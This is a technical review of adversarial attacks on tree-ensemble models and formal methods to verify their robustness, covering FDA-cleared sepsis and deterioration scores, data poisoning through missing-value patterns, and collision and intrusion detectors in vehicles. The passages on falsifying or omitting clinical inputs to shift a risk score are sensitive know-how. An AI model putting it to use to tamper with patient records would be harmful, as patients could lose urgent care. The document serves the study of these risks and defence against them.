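Hospital patients usually want their risk scores to be right, unlike a thief who disguises a payment to get goods or a borrower who exaggerates their income to get a loan. Patients also don't fill in the record themselves. Nurses take the readings, laboratories return the results, and a model turns them into a warning that staff may or may not act on. An attacker needs both a motive and access to the record, but an ordinary mistake in the record can do the same harm.

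### Two hospital scores built from trees

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, estimates the risk that an adult with a suspected infection has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. In April 2024 it became the first AI tool for sepsis to win authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as MedTech Dive reported. According to the FDA's review summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the model is a random forest of 1,000 trees. Its 22 inputs are the patient's age, vital signs and blood tests. The output is a score from 0 to 100, and three fixed cut-offs sort patients into four categories:

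| Category | Score | Patients | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 12.2 | 232 | 7 (3.0%) |
| Medium | 12.2 to 30.6 | 157 | 20 (12.7%) |
| High | 30.6 to 87.2 | 276 | 101 (36.6%) |
| Very high | 87.2 or more | 33 | 23 (69.7%) |

These 698 patients came from three hospitals that supplied no training data, although two of them had supplied patients for the tuning set. The AUC was 0.81 when a majority of three physicians decided who had sepsis, and 0.84 for the cases on which all three agreed.

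eCARTv5, made by AgileMD, covers a wider range of emergencies. It predicts whether an adult on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. AgileMD's summary for the FDA, which Innolitics also reproduces, describes the model as a gradient boosted machine, the usual name for boosted trees. The FDA cleared it in June 2024, and the registry entry in CHAI's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* lists it as in production since that July. Its AUC was 0.835 on 1.77 million past hospital stays and 0.828 on about 206,000 later ones at the same three health systems.

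An AUC of 0.83 still leaves many errors when the outcome is rare. In the later group, only 1.3% of scores were followed by a death or transfer within a day. At the lower of eCART's two alert levels, the model caught 48.8% of those cases, and only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, which is about ten false alarms for every true one. Someone trying to hide a patient's deterioration might find that the model had already missed it, and a forged alarm would be hard to tell from the ordinary false ones.

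Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, also has a sepsis model, now in its second version. MedTech Dive noted that hospitals were already using sepsis tools without FDA review when Prenosis won its authorisation. That authorisation was the first of its kind, so at the time there was no equivalent summary for Epic's model that outsiders could use to establish whether it was a tree ensemble.

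### Who could alter a record, and why

In *Science* in 2019, Samuel Finlayson and colleagues stressed money as the motive for altering inputs. An American healthcare provider's income depends on the codes and evidence it sends to insurers, and some providers already choose whichever codes pay best. If an insurer uses a model to approve claims, providers have a reason to look for inputs that will get approved. The argument fits claims-screening models, which could well be tree ensembles. It fits eCART and Sepsis ImmunoScore less well, because their stated purpose is to help staff judge a patient's condition.

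Patients have little influence over the inputs to a clinical risk score. They could breathe faster while a nurse counts their breaths, but they can't choose their creatinine level, a blood measure of kidney function. An employee or intruder who can edit the record could change any value. But someone with that access who wanted to harm a patient could also delete an allergy or raise a drug dose, which takes no knowledge of the model. Small changes computed to shift the score would appeal mainly to someone who needed the tampering to go unnoticed.

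Both products run in the cloud, so an attacker might also alter values on their way there and leave the hospital's own record intact. AgileMD uses only validated data, such as vital signs that a nurse has confirmed, so a compromised bedside monitor can't feed false readings to eCART unless a nurse accepts them. Sepsis ImmunoScore displays the main input values next to the score. This gives a doctor a chance to notice a blood pressure that doesn't match the patient, but a change from just above a threshold to just below it would look normal.

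An attacker would also have to keep altering inputs for longer with eCART than with Sepsis ImmunoScore. eCART calculates a new score whenever staff record a vital sign. It produced 21.5 million scores in the later validation group, about 104 per hospital stay, so hiding a patient's deterioration would mean altering many successive sets of readings. Sepsis ImmunoScore gives one result per order, like a laboratory test. One successful alteration could therefore be enough, although the doctor would still have the rest of the patient's chart and should not rely on the score alone.

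### Errors that nobody intended

Clinical models receive wrong values even without an attacker. Exarchos, Dimakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Five-year dementia prediction and decision support system based on real-world data*, trained random forests and XGBoost models on records from the Johns Hopkins health system. Many measurements were stored as text, which made typing errors more likely, and laboratories reported the same test in different units. The researchers expressed each result relative to the laboratory's normal range, which accompanied 94% of the records, instead of converting the units.

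A unit error has a bounded effect on a tree ensemble's score, but not on a linear model's. A creatinine level of 1 milligram per decilitre is about 88 micromoles per litre, the unit common in Europe. If 88 is entered into a linear model built for milligrams per decilitre, creatinine contributes about 88 times too much to the score. In a tree ensemble whose highest creatinine threshold is 6, entering 88 has the same effect as entering 6.1. The patient still looks as if their kidneys were failing, but a larger value would not change the score.

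One defence is to correct implausible values before the model receives them. Arora, Mortagy and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Clinical Decision Support through Interpretable Machine Learning and Error Handling*, had three physicians write rules for what is physically possible. For example, heart rate must lie between 30 and 200 beats per minute, and if bicarbonate is below 10, base excess (another measure of the blood's acidity) can't be positive. A mixed-integer program then moves each record to the nearest point that satisfies all the rules. Kantchelian and colleagues used the same kind of program in their exact attack to find the nearest record with a different label.

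Arora and colleagues tested the correction on XGBoost models that predict sepsis six hours ahead, using intensive-care data on 40,336 patients. On test data, the AUC rose from 0.785 to 0.882 with correction, and to 0.907 when they also added fields that measure how far each patient is from healthy values. With correction alone, the PR-AUC rose from 0.176 to 0.684. This is a surprisingly large gain from removing errors, and part of it probably comes from better estimates of missing values. For example, if diastolic blood pressure is missing, the program fills in 70 and then adjusts it to agree with the other pressure readings.

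The experiment also corrected both the training and the test records, so it doesn't show how much a single wrong value harms a finished model. The correction wouldn't stop a careful attacker either. A lactate result altered from 2.1 to 1.9 doesn't break any physical rule, so the program would leave the altered value in place.

### What the manufacturers tested

The FDA's (2024) order authorising Sepsis ImmunoScore requires makers of such software to test how reproducible the output is when the inputs change, study missing inputs, and show that the risk score is monotonic. The main test of monotonicity for Sepsis ImmunoScore was whether sepsis became more common from one risk category to the next. A model can pass that test and still give some patients a lower score when their lactate rises, because the test checks how the model ranks patients, not how each input affects the score.

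Prenosis tested the effect of input errors by simulating 1,000 altered versions of each validation patient's inputs, with various combinations of bias and random error. It took the error sizes from federal laboratory standards and the academic literature. This is a sensible test of normal measurement error but not an adversarial test, because it samples errors instead of searching for the worst one.

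Random simulation can miss a combination of errors that an attacker with the model could search for directly. Suppose a patient drops from the high category to the medium one only if ten inputs err in particular directions. If each error is independently as likely to go up as down, about one simulated record in 1,024 would have all ten, and the chance that none of the 1,000 versions does is 38%. Prenosis also reported the spread of each patient's scores partly as an interquartile range, the range of the middle half, which a single extreme score in 1,000 would barely affect.

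Another of Prenosis's checks shows that small, non-malicious differences can change a patient's risk category. The company had measured procalcitonin, a blood marker of infection, in frozen samples. It compared the scores based on these measurements with scores based on fresh samples from 106 cases, changing only this one of the 22 inputs. Three cases (about 3%) moved to a neighbouring category. In each, the score was close to a cut-off and changed by less than 0.4 points. Changes this small should matter little if doctors read the score itself, but they matter more if a hospital ties treatment to the category.

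Innolitics' overview of Sepsis ImmunoScore lists "adversarial example mitigation" among the cybersecurity features, along with a threat model and an inventory of software components. The entry names no attack and gives no success rate, so it indicates that Prenosis considered the problem but does not show how well the forest resists adversarial examples. AgileMD's summary for eCART does not mention adversarial testing.

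### When leaving out a test changes the score

Hospital records have many gaps because doctors order only the tests they think a patient needs. In the Johns Hopkins data, 78% of the values were missing. Exarchos and colleagues dropped the fields with the most missing values, reducing the number of fields from 1,193 to 166. They left the remaining gaps unfilled because a missing test can itself be informative.

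XGBoost deals with such gaps during training. At each split, it tries sending all the records without a value down one branch, then the other. Whichever choice fits the training data better becomes the default for missing values at that split.

The following two-split tree is an illustration with invented numbers, not part of any real product. The model has a constant of −0.5, and its only tree first tests lactate, which tends to rise in severe sepsis:

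- If lactate is below 2.0, or missing, the tree adds −1.5.
- If lactate is 2.0 or more, the tree tests systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings. It adds 1.4 if the pressure is below 100 and 0.2 otherwise.

Missing values go to the low-lactate branch because, in the imagined training data, doctors rarely ordered the test for patients who looked well. Perhaps 3% of patients without a result had sepsis, compared with 5% of those below 2.0 and 30% of those above. Now take a patient with a blood pressure of 94:

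| Lactate | Branch | Score | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | High lactate, low pressure | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 1.9 | Low lactate | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| No result | Default (low lactate) | −2.0 | 0.12 |

Omitting the lactate test lowers the predicted risk from 71% to 12%, as much as falsifying the result would. The low blood pressure no longer affects the prediction, because the tree checks it only on the high-lactate branch. With hundreds of trees the effect would usually be smaller, since other trees would still use the blood pressure, but the omission would affect every tree that checks lactate on the patient's path.

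Whether a missing result raises or lowers the score depends on why results were missing in the training data. If staff had skipped the test mainly in emergencies, for lack of time, XGBoost might have sent missing values down the high-risk branch, and an omission would raise the score. A change in hospital routine can therefore make the default branch wrong. If the lactate analyser breaks down overnight, the model in the example treats every new patient as someone whose doctor saw no need for the test.

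The usual distance measures handle deletion badly. Moving the patient's lactate from 3.1 to just below 2.0 is a change of about 1.1, but a change from 3.1 to a blank has no obvious numerical size. Under L0, the deletion counts as one changed field, but a proof that no numerical change of up to 0.5 can flip the decision would not cover it. Deletion may also be the easiest change to make, because it leaves a valid record and only requires someone to cancel, delay or forget a test.

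Sepsis ImmunoScore avoids default branches. It gives no score if any of twelve required inputs is still missing after three and a half hours. The other ten inputs, which include lactate, are optional, and separate random forests use the patient's other results to estimate any that are missing. An omission therefore has a less drastic effect than in the toy tree, but the estimate can still be wrong for an unusual patient. For example, if lactate is far higher than the other results would suggest, the estimate will probably be too low. The screen lists unavailable results, so a doctor can see which ones are missing. AgileMD's summary does not describe how eCART handles a missing test.

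### Attacks on models of health records

The best-documented attacks on health-record models concern other kinds of model. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep Predictive Models*, attacked an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a patient's measurements in order of time. It predicted deaths in hospital from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. Their attack looks for an altered record X′ that minimises

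max(s_old − s_new, 0) + λ × L1 distance between X′ and X,

where s_old is the network's score for its original prediction and s_new its score for the opposite one. The first term reaches zero once the prediction is about to flip. The second makes every change costly, and the attack shrinks very small changes to zero, so the final record differs from the original in few places. The researchers wanted few changes for a medical reason. An attack that altered many entries at once might add both hypertension and heart failure to a record, and that would describe a patient with a different disease.

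Their purpose was to identify the measurements that the attack often exploits, because recording errors in those could do the most damage and staff could take extra care with them. They found that a slight change could make the network classify a dying patient as likely to survive, especially if the patient was already close to the decision boundary. The method follows the network's gradient, so it would not work on eCART. But the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues also minimises L1 distance, so AgileMD could in principle use it to identify such measurements for boosted trees.

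Diagnosis and prescription codes can't be changed by small amounts, so *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) removes, replaces or adds whole codes. It targets survival models, which estimate how long a patient has until an event such as death. A replacement code must belong to the same group as the original in a medical classification and often occur together with it. The second condition rules out swapping type 1 diabetes for type 2, which are in the same group but almost never occur in the same patient. The attack ranks possible changes by their effect on the prediction and by how well they preserve the record's medical meaning, then makes the highest-ranked changes first.

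The attack aims to make a survival model rank patients in the wrong order. Ranking is usually measured by the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs that the model orders correctly. Suppose three patients die after 10, 20 and 40 days, and a model predicts 12, 18 and 35. All three pairs are ordered correctly, so the index is 1. If an attack raises the first prediction to 25 days, the model ranks the most urgent patient behind the second, and the index falls to 0.67. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues warn that a critical patient could lose priority for intensive care this way. The attack's search needs only the model's output, so it could also run against a tree-based survival model. Success against one such model would still be weak evidence about a score like eCART, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from vital signs and laboratory results.

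Attackers can also use missing values as a hidden trigger. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, poisoned the training data of models that predict deaths in MIMIC-III. Each record has 816 cells (17 measurements over 48 hours), and on average 57% are empty. The models also received a mask, a second table marking which cells held real measurements. The attackers rearranged the gaps in a few training records into a chosen pattern and gave those records the wrong outcome. The models learned to associate the pattern with that outcome, so the attackers could produce the same false prediction for a new patient by imposing the pattern on the patient's record. A neural network generated patterns that resembled ordinary gaps, which made them less likely to be noticed by a person checking the data.

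The attack targeted a linear model and three neural networks. With 0.4% of the training records poisoned, the linear model misclassified 98% of the altered test records. With 2% poisoned, the PR-AUC on altered records fell by as much as 0.45, to below the 0.115 that guessing would give. On unaltered records it fell by about 0.01 on average, so routine accuracy checks would probably not have revealed the attack.

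In a training set the size of Prenosis's, with 2,366 patients, 0.4% would be nine or ten records. That might not be enough to compromise Sepsis ImmunoScore, because Joe and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is difficult when a model doesn't learn from a mask, and the FDA's summary lists imputation flags among the software's outputs, not among its 22 inputs. An XGBoost model with default branches is a more plausible target, because it can respond to missing values even without a mask. Joe and colleagues did not test whether such a model would learn the pattern as easily as a linear model.

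Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for boosted trees on medical data. For the diabetes and breast-cancer datasets, they computed the exact distance from an input to the nearest one that changes the prediction. But both datasets are small, every field was allowed to change freely, and neither model was a hospital product. To learn how easily a deployed score could flip, its manufacturer would have to compute these distances for real patients and compare them with the normal error of each test.

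## Vehicle collision detection: proving that small changes cannot flip a forest

In a vehicle, an ordinary sensor error could flip a model's decision just as an attack could. Robustness verification proves that no change within a perturbation budget, whether from an error or an attack, flips a given decision. Researchers in Sweden have developed such proofs for a tree ensemble that predicts whether two vehicles will collide.

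### Trees and neural networks in vehicles

Vehicles mostly use neural networks to recognise pedestrians, lanes and other cars in camera images. Tree ensembles suit vehicle systems that take a few measurements as input. Researchers have tried using them to predict collisions from positions and speeds, diagnose faults from a motor's electrical signals, and detect intrusions in the network that connects a car's control units.

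None of the studies discussed here reports a tree ensemble making decisions in a vehicle on the road. The collision model was trained on simulated journeys. The intrusion detectors were trained on network traffic recorded in a Hyundai and a Ford, but the researchers tested them on an ordinary computer. In aircraft collision avoidance, the original prototype used neural networks, and the boosted trees were a later imitation. The studies therefore show what engineers could prove about such a model, but provide little evidence of how often manufacturers use one.

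Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) write in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* that organisations designing safety-critical systems can't yet argue convincingly that software built with machine learning is safe to operate. They suggest tree ensembles as an alternative to neural networks where verification matters, because trees have a simpler structure. Törnblom worked at Saab, the Swedish aerospace and defence company.

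### A collision detector with six inputs

The detector's six inputs describe the second vehicle's position relative to the first, its speed and starting direction, and how fast each vehicle is turning. A simulator from an earlier study of neural networks supplied 30,000 training cases and 3,000 test cases. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained random forests and boosted ensembles of 20 or 25 trees on the training cases.

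They then let all six inputs of each test case change at once, by up to 0.05 in either direction. This is 5% of the range for positions, speeds and directions, which run from 0 to 1, and 2.5% for turning rates, which run from −1 to 1. A case counted as robust only if the model classified it correctly and no combination of these changes produced an error.

There are infinitely many such combinations, but the output of a tree ensemble is constant inside each box, so a program can check the boxes instead. The researchers' tool, VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), starts with the box of allowed inputs around a test case. The first tree cuts this box into smaller ones, one for each leaf that the altered case could reach. VoTE takes one of them, cuts it again with the second tree, and continues to the last tree, adding up the leaf values as it goes. If a finished box has the wrong output, VoTE stops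 and returns it as a counterexample. VoTE has proved the case robust once every finished box has the right output.

A forest of 20 trees of depth ten could in principle have 2^200 combinations of leaves, or about 10^60, but most of them are impossible. The trees of the toy fraud detector have two, three and two leaves, which makes 12 combinations, but only seven can occur. For example, no payment is both at most €100 and over €250. VoTE drops a combination as soon as its box is empty. It also examines the smaller part of each cut first, which tends to expose empty boxes sooner. This order made verifying the forests 1.3 to 2.5 times faster than a fixed order did.

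| Model | Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Time for all test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 20 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 s |
| Random forest | 10 | 25 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 286 s |
| Random forest | 20 | 20 | 94.2% | 29.5% | 367 s |
| Random forest | 20 | 25 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 2,520 s |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 20 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 s |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 25 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 2 s |
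| Boosted trees | 15 | 20 | 95.8% | 34.0% | 222 s |
| Boosted trees | 15 | 25 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 511 s |

The largest forest classified 94.5% of the test cases correctly, but its decision was robust in only 29.6%. VoTE's search is exhaustive, so in the other 64.9% of test cases that the forest got right, some allowed change does flip the decision. The deeper models were more accurate but less robust.

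A flip can be correct, however, because a 5% shift in position can turn a near miss into a collision. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani acknowledge that no classifier can be robust right next to the boundary between its classes, but their percentages include any test cases that lie there. The 29.6% figure therefore probably understates how well the forest handles cases with a clear right answer.

With 25 trees instead of 20, verification took five to seven times as long for the forests and two to three times as long for the boosted trees. The researchers also retrained the models with 25 randomly disturbed copies of every training case. This raised the robust share from 50.3% to 60.0% for the 25-tree forest of depth 10, but only from 29.6% to 32.7% for the forest of depth 20. Verifying the deeper forest then took almost 15 hours instead of 42 minutes, probably because the noisy data produced trees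 with more long branches.

VoTE worked much less well on models with many inputs. On the 784-pixel MNIST digits, the researchers tried to list every possible box of an ensemble with only five trees of depth ten, and stopped after 72 hours without finishing. With so many inputs, any two trees test few of the same ones, so VoTE can rule out few combinations of leaves as impossible.

### Estimating before cutting

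In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani reduced the work by estimating the output before each cut. For the current box, the new version of VoTE adds up the lowest values that the remaining trees could contribute, and then the highest. If every output between these totals gives the same decision, VoTE stops cutting the box. Otherwise it cuts the box with the next tree and makes a new estimate for each part.

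Suppose the toy fraud detector blocks a payment of €260 made four minutes after the last one, and the thief can change the amount by up to €20 and the time by up to two minutes. Tree 1 adds 1.2 and tree 2 adds 0.9 anywhere in that range, while tree 3 adds either −0.2 or 1.0. The lowest possible score is therefore −1.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.9. Because this single sum is positive, it proves that the bank will block every version of the payment the thief can make.

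On the collision detector, the estimates cut the verification time for a forest of 25 trees of depth 15 from 1,637 seconds to 2. For boosted trees of the same size, it fell from 576 seconds to 5. The researchers could now also let all 784 pixels of the digit images vary by one grey level. Verifying a forest of 50 trees took about two hours and proved 31.4% of the images robust, but with 75 trees of the same depth they got no result. Verification time also varied greatly between images, and in one long experiment a single image took 34% of the running time.

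Adding processor cores speeds up verification but does not eliminate timeouts. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) reports that the largest digit forest took 7,860 seconds on one core and 296 on 32 cores. With 32 cores, 95 images reached the 60-second limit without an answer, slightly more than the 84 on one core. That forest had 75 trees of depth five, and many production models are larger.

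### Leaves that cannot occur together

An analyst who doesn't need the exact minimal evasion distance, the size of the smallest change that flips a decision, can calculate limits on it instead. Any decision-flipping change that an attack finds gives an upper limit. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes a lower limit, a distance within which no change can flip the decision.

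An invented warning system with two trees shows how. A car will reach a junction in 11 seconds, and the only input, t, is the number of seconds until another vehicle gets there. The system warns the driver if the two trees add up to a positive score:

- Tree 1 adds −4 if t is at most 5, −1 if t is over 5 and at most 10, and 2 if t is over 10.
- Tree 2 adds 2 if t is at most 12, −1 if t is over 12 and at most 17, and −4 if t is over 17.

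| t (seconds) | Up to 5 | Over 5, up to 10 | Over 10, up to 12 | Over 12, up to 17 | Over 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Warning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the sensor reports t = 11 and could be wrong by two seconds either way, so the true value is between 9 and 13. Each tree could then add as little as −1. The simplest estimate adds these worst values and gets −2, which would cancel the warning, so this estimate can't rule out a lost warning. But tree 1 adds −1 only if t is at most 10, and tree 2 adds −1 only if t is over 12, so they can't both add −1 at once. The lowest possible score is 1, so a sensor error of up to two seconds can't cancel the warning.

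The same check works for other sensor errors. Taking each tree's worst leaf separately and adding them up proves that the warning cannot flip for errors of up to one second. Checking which leaves can occur together extends the proof to any error under six seconds, which is the true limit.

Chen and colleagues apply this check to larger ensembles by linking any two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all the boxes share a region. A program therefore only needs to check pairs of boxes to tell whether a set of leaves, one from each tree, can occur together.

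The number of possible groups still grows exponentially with the number of trees, so the method merges trees in small sets (two to four trees in the experiments) and keeps only the combinations of leaves that can occur within each set. It adds up the outputs of the worst combination from each set. Further rounds merge the sets and tighten the estimate, and the analyst can stop after any round with a valid lower limit. To turn these yes-or-no checks into a distance, a ten-step binary search repeats them with different budgets, as *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) also describes.

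The table gives average L∞ distances for ordinary boosted trees, with every field scaled from 0 to 1. The exact values come from the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues, and the upper limits come from the decision-only attack of Cheng and colleagues. Times are per record.

| Data set | Lower limit (Chen) | Exact distance | Upper limit (attack) | Time, lower limit | Time, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
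| Breast cancer | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.221 | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| Diabetes | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| Forest cover type | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.058 | 3.4 s | 355 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.015 | 1.3 s | 68 min |
| Web spam | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 0.027 | 0.4 s | 47 s |

On HIGGS, the lower limit is 79% of the exact distance and takes about 1.3 seconds to compute, compared with 68 minutes for the exact distance. The web spam limit is the loosest of the five, at 66%, but the attack is much less accurate, since the smallest change it finds is about 35 times larger than necessary. An attack that misses small changes makes a fragile model look safe, while a lower limit that is too small understates how robust the model is.

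The box of allowed changes can have a different width for each input, so an engineer could give each sensor its own tolerance and hold constant the fields that nobody can alter. A box cannot express an equation between inputs, such as the instalment formula in a loan file, but the proof still holds because such equations only reduce the attacker's options.

### Keeping the thresholds apart

Verification is difficult in the junction example because the two trees have thresholds at 10 and 12, and an error of two seconds could move a reading of 11 across either one. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) train "large-spread" forests, in which this can't happen. Any two thresholds on the same input in different trees must be more than 2k apart, where k is the most an attacker can change that input.

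With k = 2, the gap must be more than 4. The thresholds at 10 and 12 violate the condition, but thresholds at 12 and 17 in different trees would satisfy it. When the condition holds, an allowed change can't cross thresholds from two trees, because it can move a reading only within an interval 2k wide. An attacker must therefore change a different input for each tree they want to mislead, and the changes can't cancel each other out.

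The verifier can therefore analyze each tree separately and combine the results. In the 2023 method, every tree has one vote. The verifier finds the smallest change that makes each tree vote wrongly, sorts these changes by size, and combines them from the smallest up until they either flip the majority or exceed the budget. For m trees with N nodes in total, the running time is proportional to N + m log m, whereas verifying an arbitrary ensemble is NP-complete. Calzavara and colleagues verified their forests on four public data sets within seconds.

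Calzavara and colleagues get such a forest by training an ordinary one and pruning it until it meets the condition. In the junction example, removing the threshold at 12 from tree 2 would be enough, leaving 5 and 10 in one tree and 17 in the other. The system could then no longer distinguish an arrival at 11 seconds from one at 16. The researchers describe the resulting loss of accuracy on unaltered data as acceptable, and found the pruned forests more robust than ordinary ones.

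The size of the loss should depend heavily on the budget. In the collision study, most inputs run from 0 to 1 and the budget k is 0.05, so thresholds from different trees would have to be more than 0.1 apart. At most ten trees could then use any one of those inputs, and in a forest of 25, at least 15 would have to rely on the detector's five other inputs. With a budget of 0.001, the same condition would hardly restrict the forest.

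*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted models such as those trained with LightGBM. A boosted tree contributes a number instead of a vote, so the verifier must calculate how far an attacker with a limited budget could push the total. The paper treats this as an optimisation problem and gives efficient ways to solve it in practical cases. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy on public data sets, which suggests that the spacing need not reduce accuracy much, at least for the attack budgets and data sets tested. It also confirms that verification of ordinary ensembles does not scale to large models.

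### One input and one distance

A proof for one test case with a budget of 0.05 does not cover the same case with a budget of 0.06, or the next case that a vehicle meets. It also covers only the kind of change that the distance measures. For example, a failed sensor that returns zero may shift one input by its whole range, which is far more than the budget allows. Different rounding could also change the result, so VoTE uses the same precision and order of additions as the software it verifies.

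In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues address how measured robustness depends on the choice of test cases. They compare two test sets for the same decision tree, each with ten points in nearly the same positions as the other's. The tree's accuracy is 0.9 on both, but its robustness is 0.7 on the first and 0.4 on the second, because more points in the second set lie close to a decision boundary. An engineer who tested only on the first set would overestimate the tree's robustness.

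Their alternative measure is resilience. A model is resilient on a record if it is robust there and no allowed change flips its decision on any neighbouring record that could have been drawn instead. In the example, both test sets have a resilience of 0.4. To measure resilience, the researchers use only the model to search for parts of the input space where no attack can succeed. They count the model as resilient on a record if it is robust there and the record's whole neighbourhood lies inside those parts. The search may miss some safe areas, so the result is a lower bound.

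One of their four data sets, Sensorless, contains electrical measurements from motors with intact and defective parts. The attacker could change any one of 48 inputs by up to 0.2 of its range, and neighbouring records differed by at most 0.03 in each input. To check the lower limit, the researchers also moved the test records to random neighbouring positions 100 times and kept the worst results.

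| Model | Accuracy | Robustness | Robustness in unfavourable positions | Resilience (lower limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree, depth 5 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.401 | 0.399 |
| Five trees, depth 3 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.918 | 0.912 |
| Nine trees, depth 3 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.942 | 0.905 |

The single tree looks almost as safe as the forests by the usual measure, robustness, at 0.933, but small shifts in the test records reduce this to 0.401. The low resilience figure is therefore accurate, not merely cautious. In other cases the difference was much smaller, often around 0.06.

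Resilience adds less when the attacker and chance affect the inputs in the same way. If an attacker can move every input by up to 0.05, and neighbouring records differ by up to 0.01 in every input, then resilience is the same as robustness with a budget of 0.06. The measure is more informative when the attacker and chance affect the inputs differently, as in the motor experiment, where an attacker tampers with one sensor while all of them vary a little. In either case, someone has to decide how large a neighbourhood is realistic.

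Resilience is also slow to compute. On a small diabetes dataset, the analysis took seconds for nine trees and about 16 minutes for 17, although it has to run only once per model. Preliminary tests on the digit images suggested that it would scale poorly to models with hundreds of inputs.

### Proving that a model follows a rule

Engineers can also verify that a rule holds across a whole region of inputs, not only for their test cases. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did this in 2021 for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to avoid others. The prototype's designers had computed a table of the best advice for each situation. It was too large to store conveniently, so other researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks. Under one of ten published rules for these networks, if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the system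 must either repeat that advice or report no conflict.

The original table was not public, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani sampled two million situations for each network and trained boosted ensembles of 200 trees on half of them. Because the networks were known to break some of the rules, the researchers replaced every example that broke one, so that the trees learned only from correct advice. All the ensembles were more than 95% accurate.

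VoTE checked each rule on every model the rule applied to, which ranged from one model to all 45. Of the 175 checks, 168 passed and seven failed. One rule failed on four of 40 models, and three others each failed on the only model they applied to. Correct training examples and high accuracy therefore did not guarantee that a model would follow the rules everywhere. Most checks took about a second per model, and the slowest took about ten minutes. The researchers describe the ten rules as sanity checks, not a complete safety argument.

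Proving a rule about single decisions doesn't show whether a sequence of them ends safely. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues verify tree ensembles that choose actions. They adapt a method designed for neural networks, replacing its general-purpose solver with Veritas, the search tool that Cascioli and colleagues also used to generate attacks.

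### Checking messages at run time

In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani use the counterexamples from failed proofs in Iceman (2024), a program designed to recognise evasion attacks as they arrive. Two of their four data sets contain messages sent between a car's control units over a controller area network (CAN), one from a 2010 Hyundai Sonata and the other from a 2019 Ford.

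Before deployment, Iceman runs a modified version of VoTE on the training and validation records. The modified version records every box within the attacker's budget in which the decision flips, whereas the ordinary tool stops at the first counterexample. This took 132 minutes for the Hyundai data and 155 for the Ford data. Once deployed, Iceman compares each new message with the stored boxes, giving more weight to the inputs that matter most to the model, and marks the message as a likely evasion attempt if it is in or close to one of them. Security staff can then see whether an alert is probably a real attack, a disguised one or a false alarm.

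Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared Iceman with two other defences for random forests, GROOT and OC-Score. GROOT is a form of robust training, and OC-Score compares the leaves a new record reaches with those that known records reach. Half of the test messages were adversarial.

| Car | Defence | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai | GROOT | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
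| Hyundai | OC-Score | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Hyundai | Iceman | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Ford | GROOT | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Ford | OC-Score | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Ford | Iceman | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Iceman was the most accurate defence on both cars, and across the four data sets it was 5 to 115 times faster than OC-Score. Speed and a low false-alarm rate both matter on a vehicle network. If the false-alarm rate of 0.02 also held for ordinary traffic, a network carrying 1,000 harmless messages a second would produce 20 false alarms a second.

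Iceman builds on a verifier, but its warnings are not proofs. It stores the boxes as separate lists of intervals, one list per input, without recording which intervals belong to the same box. A harmless message can therefore match one box's interval on the first input and another box's interval on the second, without lying in either box.

The test conditions also favoured Iceman. VoTE helped generate both the attacks and the stored boxes, and the researchers tuned the alarm thresholds of Iceman and OC-Score for the best detection. They did not test an attacker who knows about Iceman and avoids the boxes. Such an attacker might escape detection more easily with a larger change that lands outside the boxes than with a small one.

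It is also unclear whether the attacks could occur on a real car. A data byte in a CAN message is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change is about 0.004 of the full range. The budget for the Hyundai data was 0.00015, which is too small to alter a byte, so an attacker could change only inputs that vary more finely, such as the timing of messages. The Ford budget of 0.005 allows a byte to change by one. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani leave limits based on the meaning of each field to future work.

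## Training trees to withstand perturbed inputs

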